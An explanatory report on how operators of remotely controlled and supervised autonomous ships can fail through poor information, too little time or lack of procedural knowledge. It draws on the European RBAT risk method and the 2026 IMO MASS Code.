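# Operator failure in remote and supervised ship operation: poor information, too little time and lack of procedural knowledge

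## Remote and supervised ship operation, and where the operator can fail

In remote ship operation, people who are not on board control a ship or some of its functions. In supervised operation, software controls the ship while a person, on board or ashore, watches it or stands ready to step in. Both depend on an operator who must act correctly when something goes wrong, despite being further from the ship than a traditional crew or having less to do with it from minute to minute.

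The standard term for such ships is maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. The *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, has been in effect since 1 July 2026. It defines a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree", which is broad enough to include remotely operated ships. A remote operations centre is the place ashore from which people operate some or all of a ship's functions, and a remote operator is a qualified person who does this work.

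Designers and regulators describe control of a ship function by function, because a single description of the whole ship is usually too coarse and the mode of operation can change several times in a voyage. For example, one ship may carry engineers, let software steer in open water and hand the steering to someone ashore for docking.

### The four parts of a control action

In *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*, Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2024) break each function down into control actions and name a performing agent, human or software, for each. They work at DNV, a Norwegian company that sets technical standards for ships, and wrote the method for the European Maritime Safety Agency. Only one agent can be responsible for a control action in normal operation. If two seem to share it, the analyst splits the action further or names the agent that makes the decision.

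Control has four parts: getting information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. If a cargo ship at night meets a ferry crossing from its starboard (right-hand) side, the international collision regulations (COLREG) require the cargo ship to keep out of the way.

Someone first has to notice the ferry, by eye or on radar, and keep checking its direction. A person can fail here simply by looking at another screen. The officer must then analyse the ferry's movement. If its compass bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships are going to collide, but an officer may have every number needed to see this and still think the ferry will pass clear. Next, the officer must choose a manoeuvre, normally an early and obvious turn to starboard that takes the ship behind the ferry. Waiting too long or turning to port is a failure of decision. Finally, the officer must carry out the turn.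 An officer who has decided correctly can still type in the new heading and never confirm it or, at a shore desk that serves several vessels, send the order to the wrong ship, a mistake that is not possible on an ordinary bridge.

A failure early in the sequence undermines the later steps. An officer who misreads the ferry's course will choose the wrong manoeuvre, even if they reason correctly from that reading and carry the manoeuvre out well.

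### One crossing, four arrangements

With a crew on board, the officer of the watch does all four parts. Radar and electronic charts help, but the same person sees the ferry, judges it, decides what to do and turns the ship, and then feels the ship respond.

A remote operator does the same work from shore, receiving information and sending orders over a data link. "Remote control" covers several jobs. The example operating states that Kvinnesland and colleagues list include three in which the operator does progressively more by hand. The operator may set only heading and speed and leave the steering to the navigation system, may drive the ship with a joystick through a separate backup controller on board, or may work each thruster with its own lever.

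Under active supervision, the software detects the ferry, calculates a turn to avoid it and makes the turn by itself. A person watches continuously, compares the camera picture with the radar and the chart, and can step in at any stage. The person's task is now to judge whether the software is avoiding the ferry properly, which requires some idea of what a proper turn would look like before the software makes one.

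Under passive supervision, nobody has to watch this crossing. An operator is available, perhaps busy with other ships, and steps in when the system prompts them, usually with an alert. If the ferry suddenly changes course and the software cannot find a safe way past, an alarm sounds ashore, and the operator must first work out which ship triggered it, where that ship is and what has happened. *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* (Krogness, July 2026) describes a design of this kind. In normal running, the shore crew sees only the most critical information from each of several vessels. When a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and rearranges the screens to show that ship in full. If several ships have trouble at once, another shore crew takes over some of the responsibility.

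Specialists disagree about whether an operator should watch a ship continuously (active supervision) or step in when the automation calls for help (passive supervision). In *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) argue against having one operator continuously watch one ship on which almost nothing happens, because people in that position lose track of the situation. They would leave operators free until the automation alerts them, provided it reliably notices when it needs help. Kvinnesland and colleagues see passive supervision as best suited to cases with enough time to intervene, and they point out that some failures produce no alarm. A wrong position may look plausible to the software, for example, and then only someone already comparing independent sources will catch it. Unannunciated failures, which the system does not report or reports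 late or misleadingly, break the condition Rødseth and Wennersberg set. Active supervision depends less on alerts, but it relies on the operator staying attentive through hours of uneventful sailing.

### What reaches the shore

An officer on a bridge gets a lot of information without asking for it. The windows give a wide view, and a light at its edge can catch the officer's eye. The officer can also hear another ship's whistle, feel the hull heel in a turn or shudder in a head sea, notice a change in the sound of the engine, and smell smoke.

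A remote operator receives only the information that sensors measure and the link transmits. The example system in the RBAT description uses radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light), ordinary and infrared cameras, satellite positioning, electronic charts and the identification signals that other ships broadcast. It also has a speed log, an echo sounder for depth, a gyro compass, a microphone, a thermometer, a wind gauge and an inertial unit that measures the ship's motion. In fog or darkness, some of these instruments work better than the naked eye. But the operator cannot feel the ship roll as a sailor on board would, and sees the roll only as a number or a moving line, if the designers chose to display it.

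Most autonomous navigation systems cannot currently evaluate sound signals or radio hails, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). COLREG relies on whistle signals as well as lights and shapes, and ships also call each other by VHF radio. A human ashore could understand both the whistles and the calls if the centre receives the audio and somebody is listening, but this may not be the case under passive supervision.

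The link between ship and operator can cause further problems. Limited bandwidth can mean a coarser picture or fewer cameras at once. Delay means that the operator sees events late. At 12 knots a ship moves about 12 metres in two seconds, which is trivial in open water but matters a great deal beside a quay. The link can also fail altogether. Kvinnesland and colleagues compare an operator who checks camera, radar and position plots against one another to an officer on a crewed bridge. The comparison is fair for what the sensors cover but has little bearing on anything else.

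The operator is trying to build situational awareness from all this. The term, which the RBAT description takes from a 1995 work by the engineer Mica Endsley, means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. For the cargo ship, that means seeing the ferry, recognizing that it is on a collision course and expecting it to be dangerously close in, say, eight minutes. A passive supervisor may have to start building this awareness when the alarm sounds, whereas an officer who has stood watch for two hours has been building it all along.

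### Operational envelope and fallback state

Every autonomous ship is designed for a limited range of situations. Its operational envelope defines what it can do and where its limits lie, including the waters, traffic, weather and communications coverage it can handle and how tasks are split between people and software. For example, a ship's envelope might include a sheltered fjord crossing in moderate wind but not the open North Sea.

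Rødseth and Wennersberg use "envelope" for the combined capabilities of the automation and the humans involved, so a handover from software to operator during a difficult crossing is a planned part of normal operation. A fault does not always take the ship outside its envelope. If one camera fails but the ship can still sail safely on its other sensors, it is in a degraded state but still within the envelope.

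When the ship cannot stay within the envelope, it should enter a fallback state that the designers have defined in advance. It may hold its position, anchor, or drift with its thrusters idle. Rødseth and Wennersberg explain that the fallback state should not carry an intolerable risk, but it need not be the least risky condition available. The ship may still be in danger, for example if it is drifting in front of a ferry. In the RBAT example, the operator typically has only a short time to take further action once the thrusters are idling.

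A fallback also needs something to trigger it. Kvinnesland and colleagues note that when a ship is fully controllable but navigating badly, the later fallback measures offer no real protection if neither software nor a human recognises the danger. The ship could then run aground even though it has several working ways to stop.

### Operator failure and the three conditions

Operator failure means that a person does not do what the situation needs, or does something wrong. In the European method, an operator's ability to act correctly depends on having information to act on, time to act, and knowledge of how to act.

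Operators can fail because they have poor information. For instance, if salt has crusted over a camera and the radar has lost a small boat in the clutter from the waves, the operator sees an empty sea and holds course, which is sensible given the information available.

An operator can have clear information and enough time but not know the procedure. Suppose the main steering control fails in open water. The alarm is clear and the nearest danger is half an hour away, but the operator has never practised switching to the backup joystick and does not know that the switch requires confirmation on a second screen.

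Time fails when the alert comes too late for a competent person to use it. Rødseth and Wennersberg put this condition into a simple inequality. Let $T_{MR}$ be the maximum time the operator needs to understand the situation well enough to control the ship safely, and $T_{DL}$ the minimum time ahead for which the automation can reliably predict that it will not need the operator. Leaving the automation unwatched is acceptable only if

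$$T_{DL} > T_{MR}$$

They think an operator in a shore centre very likely needs less than a minute. This estimate is an opinion based partly on car-driving experiments in which seven seconds seemed to be enough. It assumes a control room where each operator has at most six ships and colleagues behind the front desk take the harder cases. For a crew asleep on board with no backup ashore, they suggest 20 minutes.

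The longer an operator needs to take over, the further away the automation must recognise a problem. Two ships meeting head-on at 12 knots each close at 24 knots, or 0.4 nautical miles a minute. In a one-minute takeover, they get some 740 metres closer before the operator has begun to turn. In a twenty-minute takeover, they get eight nautical miles closer, so the automation would have to recognise the problem from further away than that. Rødseth and Wennersberg consider this feasible on the open sea in fair weather with a good long-range radar, but it plainly would not be feasible in a busy strait.

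The conditions also affect each other. With enough time, an operator can often make up for poor information by calling the other ship or switching to another sensor. An operator who does not know the procedure will spend time looking for it.

### How far operation had come by late 2026

Small survey vessels have gone furthest towards remote operation. Reach Remote 1, a 24-metre vessel built to map and inspect the seabed, operates with no crew on board. According to Krogness, it cuts crew requirements by 75 per cent, so a quarter of the people are still needed. *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* (Fenstad, 2026) reported that by May 2026 the first two uncrewed vessels from its owner, Reach Subsea, were sailing in the North Sea and in Australian waters. The company had to persuade the authorities that its control was at least as good as on a crewed vessel.

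In June 2026 the British company ACUA Ocean kept its uncrewed vessel Pioneer at sea for more than 100 hours, 16 to 20 nautical miles offshore, while staff in Plymouth monitored and controlled it. MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) reports that a separate team near Cheltenham ran one of the vessel's surveillance instruments. The survey group OMS opened a remote operations centre in Singapore in September. The people who pilot its uncrewed vessels from shore are certified master mariners, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026).

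Operators are beginning to oversee several vessels each instead of controlling one (Gilissen, 2026, *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*). Haagensen (2026), in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, wrote that one shore centre can already oversee multiple vessels in coastal surveillance work in the Middle East. Haagensen is an executive at Ocean Infinity, the company that does this work, and gave no figure for vessels per operator. The company's large survey operations still have crews on board, though smaller than before.

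Cargo ships are further behind. The all-electric Marit is built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody on board, but in July 2026 it was still awaiting final approval and carried two people who could take control if necessary. On the largest ships, most recent ventures in AI navigation only assist the bridge team, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. Polaris Shipping wants to leave the bridge empty on ocean passages. Its agreement with a shipbuilder, a navigation software company and a classification society is for a concept study, according to The Maritime Executive's *ABS, Polaris Shipping, HHI & AVIKUS Sign Agreement for Unmanned Bridge*.

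## How the European risk method defines and treats operator failure

A national authority approving a ship like the Marit must judge it largely from documents, because such ships have little operating history. When the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) took up this problem in 2020, no specific rules covered these ships. Each flag state (the country that registers a ship) could interpret the general procedure for unusual designs differently, and EMSA expected safety levels to vary as a result. It hired DNV to develop RBAT as a common method.

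The method is meant to show whether a new use of automation or remote control is at least as safe as conventional shipping. Revision 4.2 of its description, from April 2025, sets out 19 steps. An analyst works through them with web-based software, starting from the designers' account of the ship, its voyages and its staffing.

### The definition

In an appendix on causes, Kvinnesland and colleagues write that an operator failure occurs when an operator "fails to perform appropriate actions or performs an inappropriate action". They then list three things an operator needs: information that is both available and good, enough time, and knowledge of the procedures. Because operators depend on other people for most of this, they conclude that the underlying causes of an operator failure may be systematic or systemic failures. They point to the design of the system, the procedures, the operator's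 training and the assumptions in the plan for controlling risk. For example, the plan may assume a safeguard that nobody could realistically use in the conditions at sea.

A systematic failure comes from poor work at some stage of a system's life, such as an incomplete requirement, a programming error or badly planned maintenance. The fault is usually present from the start but appears only in particular circumstances. A systemic failure happens even though no single component has failed. For example, two parts may depend on each other in a way the designers overlooked, or the system may receive an input for which nobody specified a response. The two categories overlap, because a systemic failure can also be seen as a systematic one introduced with the requirements.

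Suppose a remote operator runs a ship aground because the display showed a two-minute-old position without marking it as old. The operator took an inappropriate action, but the deeper cause is a missing display requirement.

RBAT has three more categories of cause. Random hardware failures come from the physical wear of components, and their rate is statistically predictable across a large group of identical parts. Environmental causes include lightning, water and salt on sensors. Deliberate actions include hacking, sabotage and false satellite signals. Kvinnesland and colleagues accept that the six categories overlap and use them mainly as a checklist.

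An operator who meets all three conditions is able to act but can still fail. Someone with a clear radar picture, ten minutes to respond and twenty years of experience may look away at the wrong moment or press the wrong key. RBAT would have to treat distraction or fatigue as a "performance shaping factor", a broad term for anything about the person, the workplace or the context that significantly affects performance.

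The method also defines human error separately, adapting its definition from an International Electrotechnical Commission standard. A human error is a gap between what a person did or left undone and what the person intended or the task required. Programmers and maintenance technicians can make such errors, as can operators. According to a footnote, operator failure results from human errors, and performance shaping factors, such as a fault that raises no alarm, cause those errors.

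The words "intended or required" set two standards. An operator who means to enter a heading of 180 degrees but enters 080 has departed from what they intended. An operator who holds course towards a boat that no sensor shows has done what they intended, but the task required a turn. This is also a human error, so the term does not imply that the operator was at fault.

### Where the category ends

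The appendix defines operator failure broadly, but Kvinnesland and colleagues narrow the definition when they explain how to fill in the analysis. An analyst may list operator failure as a cause only if a human performs the control action. Mistakes people make while preparing, configuring or maintaining a system count as systematic failures. If a technician sets the wrong depth limit for an alarm and the ship later runs aground, the analyst records the technician's mistake as a systematic failure.

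In the European risk method, the analyst considers a remote operator's failure to activate a safeguard later, when judging the safeguards. This still counts as a type of operator failure, but not as a trigger of an unsafe condition. Operator failure is therefore expected to appear as a cause in only two kinds of function: planning the voyage, and functions whose inputs an operator can change while they run, such as a set heading or speed.

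Voyage planning is hard to classify under these rules. The same person may draw up a route and load it into the navigation system within a minute. Drawing up the route is planning, so a mistake there can be an operator failure, but loading it looks more like preparation, which would make a mistake systematic.

The boundaries matter most for supervised ships. In the earlier example, software could steer the cargo ship while a person ashore supervises. If the software does not detect the crossing ferry and the supervisor does not notice in the four minutes available, the analyst enters a hardware, systematic or systemic failure as the cause, because software is the performing agent. The supervisor appears only among the safeguards. The cause column for such a ship would therefore contain almost no operator failures, even though supervisors typically fail by not stepping in.

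This arrangement is useful because the analyst has to assume that the software has already failed and then ask whether a person could rescue the situation, which is a harder test than asking whether the person might make a mistake. It also avoids counting the same lapse twice. But the results are easy to misread, because an RBAT analysis may list no operator failures among its causes even when the ship depends heavily on its operators.

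A supervisor can also do harm by stepping in. Suppose the software is avoiding the ferry properly, but the supervisor misreads the situation, takes over and turns to port. No software fault came first, so the analyst has no reason to examine a safeguard. The analyst can still catch the case by treating the supervisor's order as a changed input, but has to think of doing so unprompted, because the entry for normal operation lists only one performing agent, which on this ship is the software.

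### From a function to its worst outcome

After describing the functions and naming the agents, the analyst applies eight guidewords to each control action. Each guideword stands for a way the action can go wrong. In the examples below, a remote operator slows a ship as it approaches a quay.

| Guideword | Illustration |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The operator never reduces speed |
| Provided when not required | The operator slows down in the fairway with another ship close behind |
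| Incapable or not fit for purpose | The operator slows down in the usual way, which cannot stop the ship in a strong following current |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The operator reduces speed after the last safe point |
| Too much or too little | The operator sets six knots instead of three |
| Stops too soon | The operator eases the reverse thrust while the ship is still moving ahead |
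| Applied too long | The operator keeps reversing until the ship backs away from the quay |
| Not followed or rejected | The operator sends the right order, but the ship is in a mode that does not accept it |

Eight guidewords and six categories of cause give 48 combinations for every control function, but analysts are not expected to examine them all. They note the guidewords that have no effect on safety and merge those that lead to the same accident, as "stops too soon" and "not provided" often do. Hardware, systematic and systemic causes usually share one scenario. Analysts can deal with most sabotage and hacking once, under the function for managing security. Kvinnesland and colleagues are less interested in the exact cause than in whether something can detect the resulting danger and act on it.

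The analyst next asks how often the ship meets conditions that could turn the failure into an accident, such as a nearby reef when the steering fails. Exposure is low if the condition is present for less than one per cent of the operating time in that phase of the voyage, medium from one to ten per cent, and high above that. The scale comes from a safety standard for road vehicles.

Then the analyst writes down any operating restrictions, such as a speed limit, and the worst credible outcome if no safeguard works. Outcomes for human safety are ranked from negligible (a single minor injury) to catastrophic (more than one death). In one of the method's examples, a ship loses control while manoeuvring in harbour at under five knots. At that speed, a collision with another ship ranks only as significant, meaning one serious injury or several lesser ones. A collision with a small boat still ranks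 as catastrophic because even a slow ship can kill the people in the boat.

The risk from small craft depends on more than the worst possible outcome. A harbour may have far fewer kayaks than ships, so exposure is lower. But a kayak may not appear on radar, and then no radar-based collision alarm will sound. Kvinnesland and colleagues conclude that the remaining risk can be higher for the kayak than for the ship. The difference comes from poor information, since an operator relying on that alarm would not be warned.

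### Failures without an alarm

From step 11 onwards, the analyst looks for whatever could stop the unsafe condition from becoming an accident. The first candidate is the failing system itself, which may detect its own fault, isolate it and switch to a spare part. RBAT gives this built-in fault handling only moderate credit, because the flaw that caused the failure can also disable the fault handling. For instance, a software error may overwrite the memory that the fault-detection routine uses.

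Failures that trigger no alarm are harder to handle. If a failure is hidden or misleading, the operator lacks good information, and if it is reported late, the operator has less time to respond. Either problem may cause an operator to fail despite knowing the procedure perfectly.

Earlier versions of RBAT had the analyst decide, for each scenario, whether the failing system would report the problem. *RBAT Part 3 Method development* (Hoem and Kvinnesland, 2025) explains that the final version dropped this choice. Analysts now assume that any unsafe condition may go unreported, and every independent safeguard must be able to detect it anyway. They can therefore no longer make a design look safe simply by assuming that the operator would get an alarm.

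An alarm from the failing system therefore counts as part of that system's built-in fault handling, not as a separate safeguard. A separate safeguard must rely on one of three other methods of detection. Another system can detect that the data it receives is missing, corrupted or late. A supervisor can compare data from several systems and spot a disagreement. Or someone can independently observe how the ship is behaving, for example by comparing the chart, the camera and the radar, which for a human means active supervision. Separate monitoring software can also alert a human, provided it can recognise the danger without help from the failed system.

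Monitoring software can easily catch a message that arrives late or out of range, but a position that arrives on time, looks normal and is wrong by half a mile is harder to detect. To catch every such error, the monitor may need to be as advanced as the system it checks and to solve the same problem in a different way. A simpler monitor is enough where an emergency shutdown at a fixed limit is the remedy, but cutting the power to a ship's thrusters is safe only in some places.

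In step 12 the analyst lists up to four safeguards for each scenario. The second must be able to handle the original problem assuming the first had no effect. For example, if a ship's positioning system drives it off station and the operator's attempt to take manual control fails, the next safeguard must work on a ship that is still driving off. This rule prevents the common, optimistic assumption that each safeguard gives the next one a little more time.

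### When an operator counts as a safeguard

In step 13, an analyst who has named an operator as a safeguard must also judge whether that person could notice the situation, understand it, choose a response and carry it out. The analyst looks for hindrances at each stage.

The hindrances to noticing all concern information. The operator may have none or too much, may easily miss or misread it, or may believe wrong information because it looks as expected. Making sense of the situation becomes harder if the operator has to remember a lot or predict uncertain events. When deciding what to do, the operator may face conflicting goals or a written procedure that does not match what is happening. The hindrances to carrying out the response include too little time, too little training to keep skills up, the limits of remote control and few chances to correct a mistake.

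The list covers all three conditions, but it mentions lack of time only at the last stage. A supervisor responding to an alarm may spend most of the available time finding out which ship is in trouble and why, so an analyst who considers time only at the final action could miss the point at which it ran out.

Kvinnesland and colleagues also warn designers that procedures and training can improve performance but should not excuse a poor design that engineers could still change. They recommend a detailed human reliability analysis when the analyst doubts that people will cope. This is a family of techniques for breaking a task into actions and examining how each could fail.

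An operator either qualifies as a safeguard or does not, even if they would probably succeed in most cases but not in fog or at the end of a night shift. This doubt can be recorded in the written reasons but not in the ranking. The method recommends conservative judgements early on, since losing a safeguard late in the design is expensive.

An operator may take part in several safeguards, but the analyst may count no more of them than there are independent ways of detecting the problem. This rule is central to how the method treats human supervision. A desk with joystick control, separate thruster levers and an emergency stop gives the operator three ways to act. If the operator relies on the same camera to know when to use any of them, they count as one safeguard, because the operator could miss a danger that the camera does not show and use none of them.

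The rules are less clear when the operator has caused the problem, for example by turning the wrong way while steering by joystick. In their general guidance, Kvinnesland and colleagues exclude any safeguard that depends on an agent that has already failed, and they require a supervisor to be independent of the performing agent. Yet their table of limits allows a human performing agent to take part in safeguards, while it bars software in the same position from all of them. The two passages are consistent if a separate system raises an alarm and the operator then corrects the turn. That is plausible if the operator's hand slipped, but much less so if they didn't know the correct procedure, because an alarm would not give it to them. According to the appendix, extra measures may be necessary where the cause is an operator failure.

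The effectiveness rating depends on how many safeguards qualify. A standard system with built-in fault handling starts at Moderate. One independent safeguard raises this to Medium, two to High, three to Very high and four to Extremely high. The analyst then combines effectiveness with exposure and severity to determine the risk.

High risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Medium risk must be reduced wherever the cost is not out of proportion to the benefit, and low risk needs no further reduction. Medium risk is a common result because independent safeguards are scarce. When the risk is medium, the analyst compares the scenario with the same unsafe condition on a ship with a normal crew, and the risk may be acceptable if the two are equivalent. This comparison requires the analyst to judge how well the normal crew would have coped.

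### The missing voyage plan

The method's worked example is an autonomous ship with no valid voyage plan. If nothing intervenes, the ship takes an arbitrary course and runs aground. The analysis lists built-in fault handling and three safeguards.

| Protection | How it works | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in fault handling | The navigation system recognises an invalid plan from its format and holds the ship in position | Yes: Moderate |
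| First safeguard | The navigation system turns away or holds position when the grounding and collision avoidance system warns it | Yes: Medium |
| Second safeguard | The remote operator sees the danger on the camera, radar or chart and turns the ship away or holds it in position | Yes: High |
| Third safeguard | The electronic chart sounds a grounding alarm and the operator responds; if the operator does not respond in time, the navigation system holds position | No |

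The third safeguard has an alarm, a human decision and an automatic response if the human does nothing, but it receives no credit because it may fail for the same reason as the first. Both rely on correct data about the ship's position and the location of shallow water. If the position is wrong by half a mile, the avoidance system and the electronic chart can both calculate that the ship is in deep water. In that case no alarm sounds, so the automatic response to an unanswered alarm never starts.

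The second safeguard is better because the operator can see the shore on camera or radar without relying on the calculated position. But Kvinnesland and colleagues also list the chart among the operator's sources. An operator who mostly watches the chart would be misled by any error in it, so the credit depends on which screen the operator watches. A designer could help by keeping the camera and radar pictures in view and having the operator compare them with the chart.

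With the built-in fault handling and two safeguards, the protection ranks as High and the risk as Medium. The analysis does not count joystick control, direct control of the thrusters or emergency shutdown toward the protection, because the difficulty here is noticing the danger.

The result also depends on the assumption that the voyage-planning software is separate from the navigation system, so that an error cannot spread between them. If that is wrong, the analysis may not be valid. The authors list the assumption as something to verify, and a detailed study of the shared causes as an action that might later justify giving the third safeguard some credit.

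Under passive supervision, the operator would be waiting for an alarm and not comparing the camera with the chart, so the second safeguard would be missing and the protection would fall from High to Medium. Kvinnesland and colleagues expect this one-level drop in many scenarios.

The rule on detection can change which safeguards earn credit. In an earlier trial, reported in *Testing of RBAT on Specific Cases of MASS Concepts* (2022), DNV's own experts applied the method to three imaginary fleets: three uncrewed cargo ships, ten small uncrewed passenger ferries, and three car ferries with a crewed bridge and remotely controlled machinery. In one scenario, a hardware fault stopped a cargo ship from detecting objects. The experts credited intervention from shore, holding position and dropping the anchor as three separate safeguards, which gave a ranking of Very high. Under the 2025 guidance,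 dropping the anchor would probably earn no credit, because it cannot reveal an object that the ship has failed to detect.

The experts concluded that RBAT could identify the main difficulties of such ships but needed adjustment to distinguish their levels of risk. The company that developed RBAT ran this workshop exercise, which is evidence that analysts can use the method but not that its rankings match what happens at sea. Hoem and Kvinnesland report that analysing safeguards was the hardest part in later tests and real projects, and that the team added a lot of guidance on it.

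### One supervisor and two ships

An RBAT analysis covers one ship at a time. For a control room shared by several ships, Kvinnesland and colleagues have the analyst change the supervision arrangements in step 18 and check which safeguards still qualify.

In one example, an operator supervises two ships that need active supervision when they enter or leave port. If both arrive together, the operator will struggle to follow them, and any safeguard that depends on active supervision may no longer count in the risk assessment. The operating company can stagger the arrivals so that only one ship needs close attention at a time, or the designers can make passive supervision sufficient throughout the voyage.

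Staggered arrivals work only if the ships keep to the timetable, and a delay could make the arrivals overlap again. Passive supervision frees the operator, but the operator's independent check of the camera and radar then no longer counts as protection. The designers have to find another way to detect a wrong position or a missing plan, or accept weaker protection.

An emergency on one ship can also leave others unsupervised. Kvinnesland and colleagues describe a room with two operators, each of whom must actively supervise at least two ships. If an emergency takes all of one operator's attention, the analysis no longer holds for the other ships. Their information may still be on the screen, but nobody has time to look at it. A sensitivity test therefore has to include emergencies as well as normal operation.

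### Why the first failure has no probability

The agency originally asked for a method based on the International Maritime Organization's guidelines for formal safety assessment, which treat risk as a combination of probability and consequence. According to DNV's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021), a meeting with the agency in October 2021 concluded that this approach was unsuitable for software-related failures. RBAT instead assumes that the failure happens and examines what could prevent an accident.

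The argument starts from the difference between hardware and software. Engineers can observe thousands of identical pumps and estimate how often one breaks. A software flaw is present in every copy from the start and appears when a particular combination of inputs occurs. Nobody knows how often that will happen, and testing cannot settle it because there are far too many possible combinations to try. A second identical computer gives little protection because it will react to the same input in the same way.

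Other industries face the same problem but still make some use of probabilities. Makers of cars, trains and aircraft assign integrity levels to their control functions. Each level sets a limit on random hardware failure and requires a corresponding degree of care in specifying, writing and checking the software. DNV finds it difficult to prove that this care makes software failures as rare as intended, but considers that the schemes work quite well in practice. Shipping has relatively few such requirements. It has relied on a crew on board who could fall back on manual control, an arrangement that remote operation changes.

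The method still contains a probability, though a less visible one. One independent safeguard raises the effectiveness by one level, and Kvinnesland and colleagues base this step on an industrial standard for safety functions that rarely have to act. Under that standard, as DNV explains, a function without a certified integrity level can claim to work at most nine times out of ten. Two such safeguards would then fail together with a probability of

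$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or once in a hundred cases, but only if they are independent. Suppose that in one case in twenty the same wrong position defeats both. They then fail together at least five times in a hundred, however good they are otherwise. This is the reason for refusing credit to the third safeguard in the voyage-plan example.

An operator who qualifies as a safeguard receives the same one level of credit as a piece of equipment. By that standard, the credit implies that the operator fails at most about one in ten times when needed. RBAT has no step for checking this figure for a human, unless doubts about the operator lead to a separate reliability analysis.

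Leaving out the probability of the first failure prevents designers from dismissing a dangerous scenario by calling it very unlikely. It also lets them begin the analysis before anyone has operated the ship, and directs their attention to the safeguards, which they can still improve.

A failure that happens weekly can receive the same ranking as one that happens once in thirty years. This is a particular weakness for operator failure. Better training or a clearer display may halve a remote operator's mistakes at the joystick, but in the standard procedure such a measure improves the ranking only if it also makes a safeguard qualify.

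The argument against probabilities is also weaker for people than for software. Human mistakes recur in similar tasks, so researchers can count them, although counts from one control room may not apply well to another. Kvinnesland and colleagues partly allow for this in step 17. If the first failure has nothing to do with software control, an analyst may argue for a lower probability and use a conventional risk table, with careful documentation. This could apply to an operator's mistake in manual steering, but not to a supervisor's failure to notice a software error, because the software error comes first.

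### Do classification societies use the same definition?

Classification societies write technical rules for ships and certify ships against them. A designer may have to satisfy both a society's rules and an authority that uses RBAT, so differences in terms can cause confusion.

The method is most closely related to DNV's own guideline for autonomous and remotely operated vessels, DNV-CG-0264. Kvinnesland and colleagues take their definition of a fallback state from the guideline's December 2024 edition and adapt their definition of the operational envelope from it. They cite no source for operator failure, so the link between the two documents does not show that both define the term the same way. The previous edition, DNV's *Autonomous and remotely operated ships* (2021), sets out principles for assessing such vessels and a process for approving new technology.

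DNV has since used the same guideline as the basis for a set of class notations, which are formal labels on a ship's certificate. It divides them by function, by where people control the ship from, and by category: remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy. The notations describe the operator's job but include no criteria for when the operator has failed at it.

The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) ties supervision to risk more directly than RBAT does. Its *Requirements for Autonomous and Remote Control Functions* (2024) sets the risk level of a function from the level of supervision and the consequences of a failure. In RBAT, supervision affects risk indirectly, through the safeguards that qualify because somebody is watching. Two analysts using different methods could therefore agree on how closely an operator watches a ship but disagree on how much that affects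 the risk.

Classification societies' codes have not always included the knowledge condition. Lloyd's Register's *Code for Unmanned Marine Systems* (2017) covers safe operation and maintenance but expressly excludes the training and qualification of operators, so a ship could meet the code without anyone having checked whether its operators knew what to do.

*Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships* (2019), a paper from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, uses another term, "human failure events", and links these events to the tasks of operators in a shore control centre. An analyst who starts from those tasks can list a supervisor's failure to intervene in time, whether or not software was steering the ship, because intervening is one of the supervisor's tasks.

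## What the 2026 international code requires for information, time and knowledge

The MASS Code does not define operator failure. In chapter 4, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) defines a failure as "the loss of the ability of an item to perform the specified function". Engineers normally use "item" for a component or a system, and rarely for a person. The chapter also defines systematic and systemic failures, much as RBAT does. If a remote operator misreads the radar and turns the wrong way, the mistake therefore fits the Code's definitions only if someone else's poor work, perhaps a designer's or a trainer's, led to it.

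Chapter 7, on risk assessment, has a similar gap. Its list of hazards includes software failure, component damage, cyber incidents, fire and electric shock, but not mistakes by operators. Applicants can add them. A footnote lists RBAT, which has its own definition of such mistakes, among other suitable methods, so two applicants could follow the Code and still classify the same mistake differently.

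*Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), submitted in February by Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS), checked the draft for consistency and found four terms for the operator: "remote operator", "ROC operator", "operator" and "human operator". The submitters could not agree on a solution and left the matter to IMO's Maritime Safety Committee.

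Three of the four terms still appear in chapter 13 of the adopted Code, but only "remote operator" has a definition. The training rules ashore apply to remote operators, while under chapter 13 "dedicated human operators" take control in an emergency. A company that keeps an engineer on call to answer alarms could therefore argue that the engineer is not a remote operator and does not need the training.

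The drafters did fix the definition of a control action. The February draft defined one as getting information, analysing it or carrying out a physical action. The adopted version adds decision-making, so the definition now matches the four parts of control in the European method. An operator who understands the situation but waits too long to turn has failed at decision-making, which the Code now counts as part of control.

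### Adoption and status

The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in London at its meeting of 13 to 22 May 2026. The Code is non-mandatory, so almost every provision uses "should", and each government decides whether to apply it. It covers cargo ships subject to SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, and the centres that operate them, but not passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft or warships. The Committee also invited governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage, a measure of internal volume. Most uncrewed vessels already at work are small, and a 24-metre vessel like Reach Remote 1 is almost certainly below that limit.

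IMO (2026) planned to re-establish a working group in December 2026 to prepare an "experience-building phase", in which governments try out the Code. It intends to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032.

### Information: software, control stations and the link

Paragraph 10.7 has the most detailed rules on information. Software should give operators accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information, and let them check at any time whether a task is going as it should. It should also give feedback on their orders, with confirmation where necessary. For example, an operator who types in a new heading but forgets to confirm it can notice the mistake if the screen still marks the old heading as active.

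Chapter 18 applies the same idea to operators ashore. They should know whether the link is working, which systems they can control and where control is currently being exercised. They should also know when conditions on the ship or in the centre have moved outside the operational envelope.

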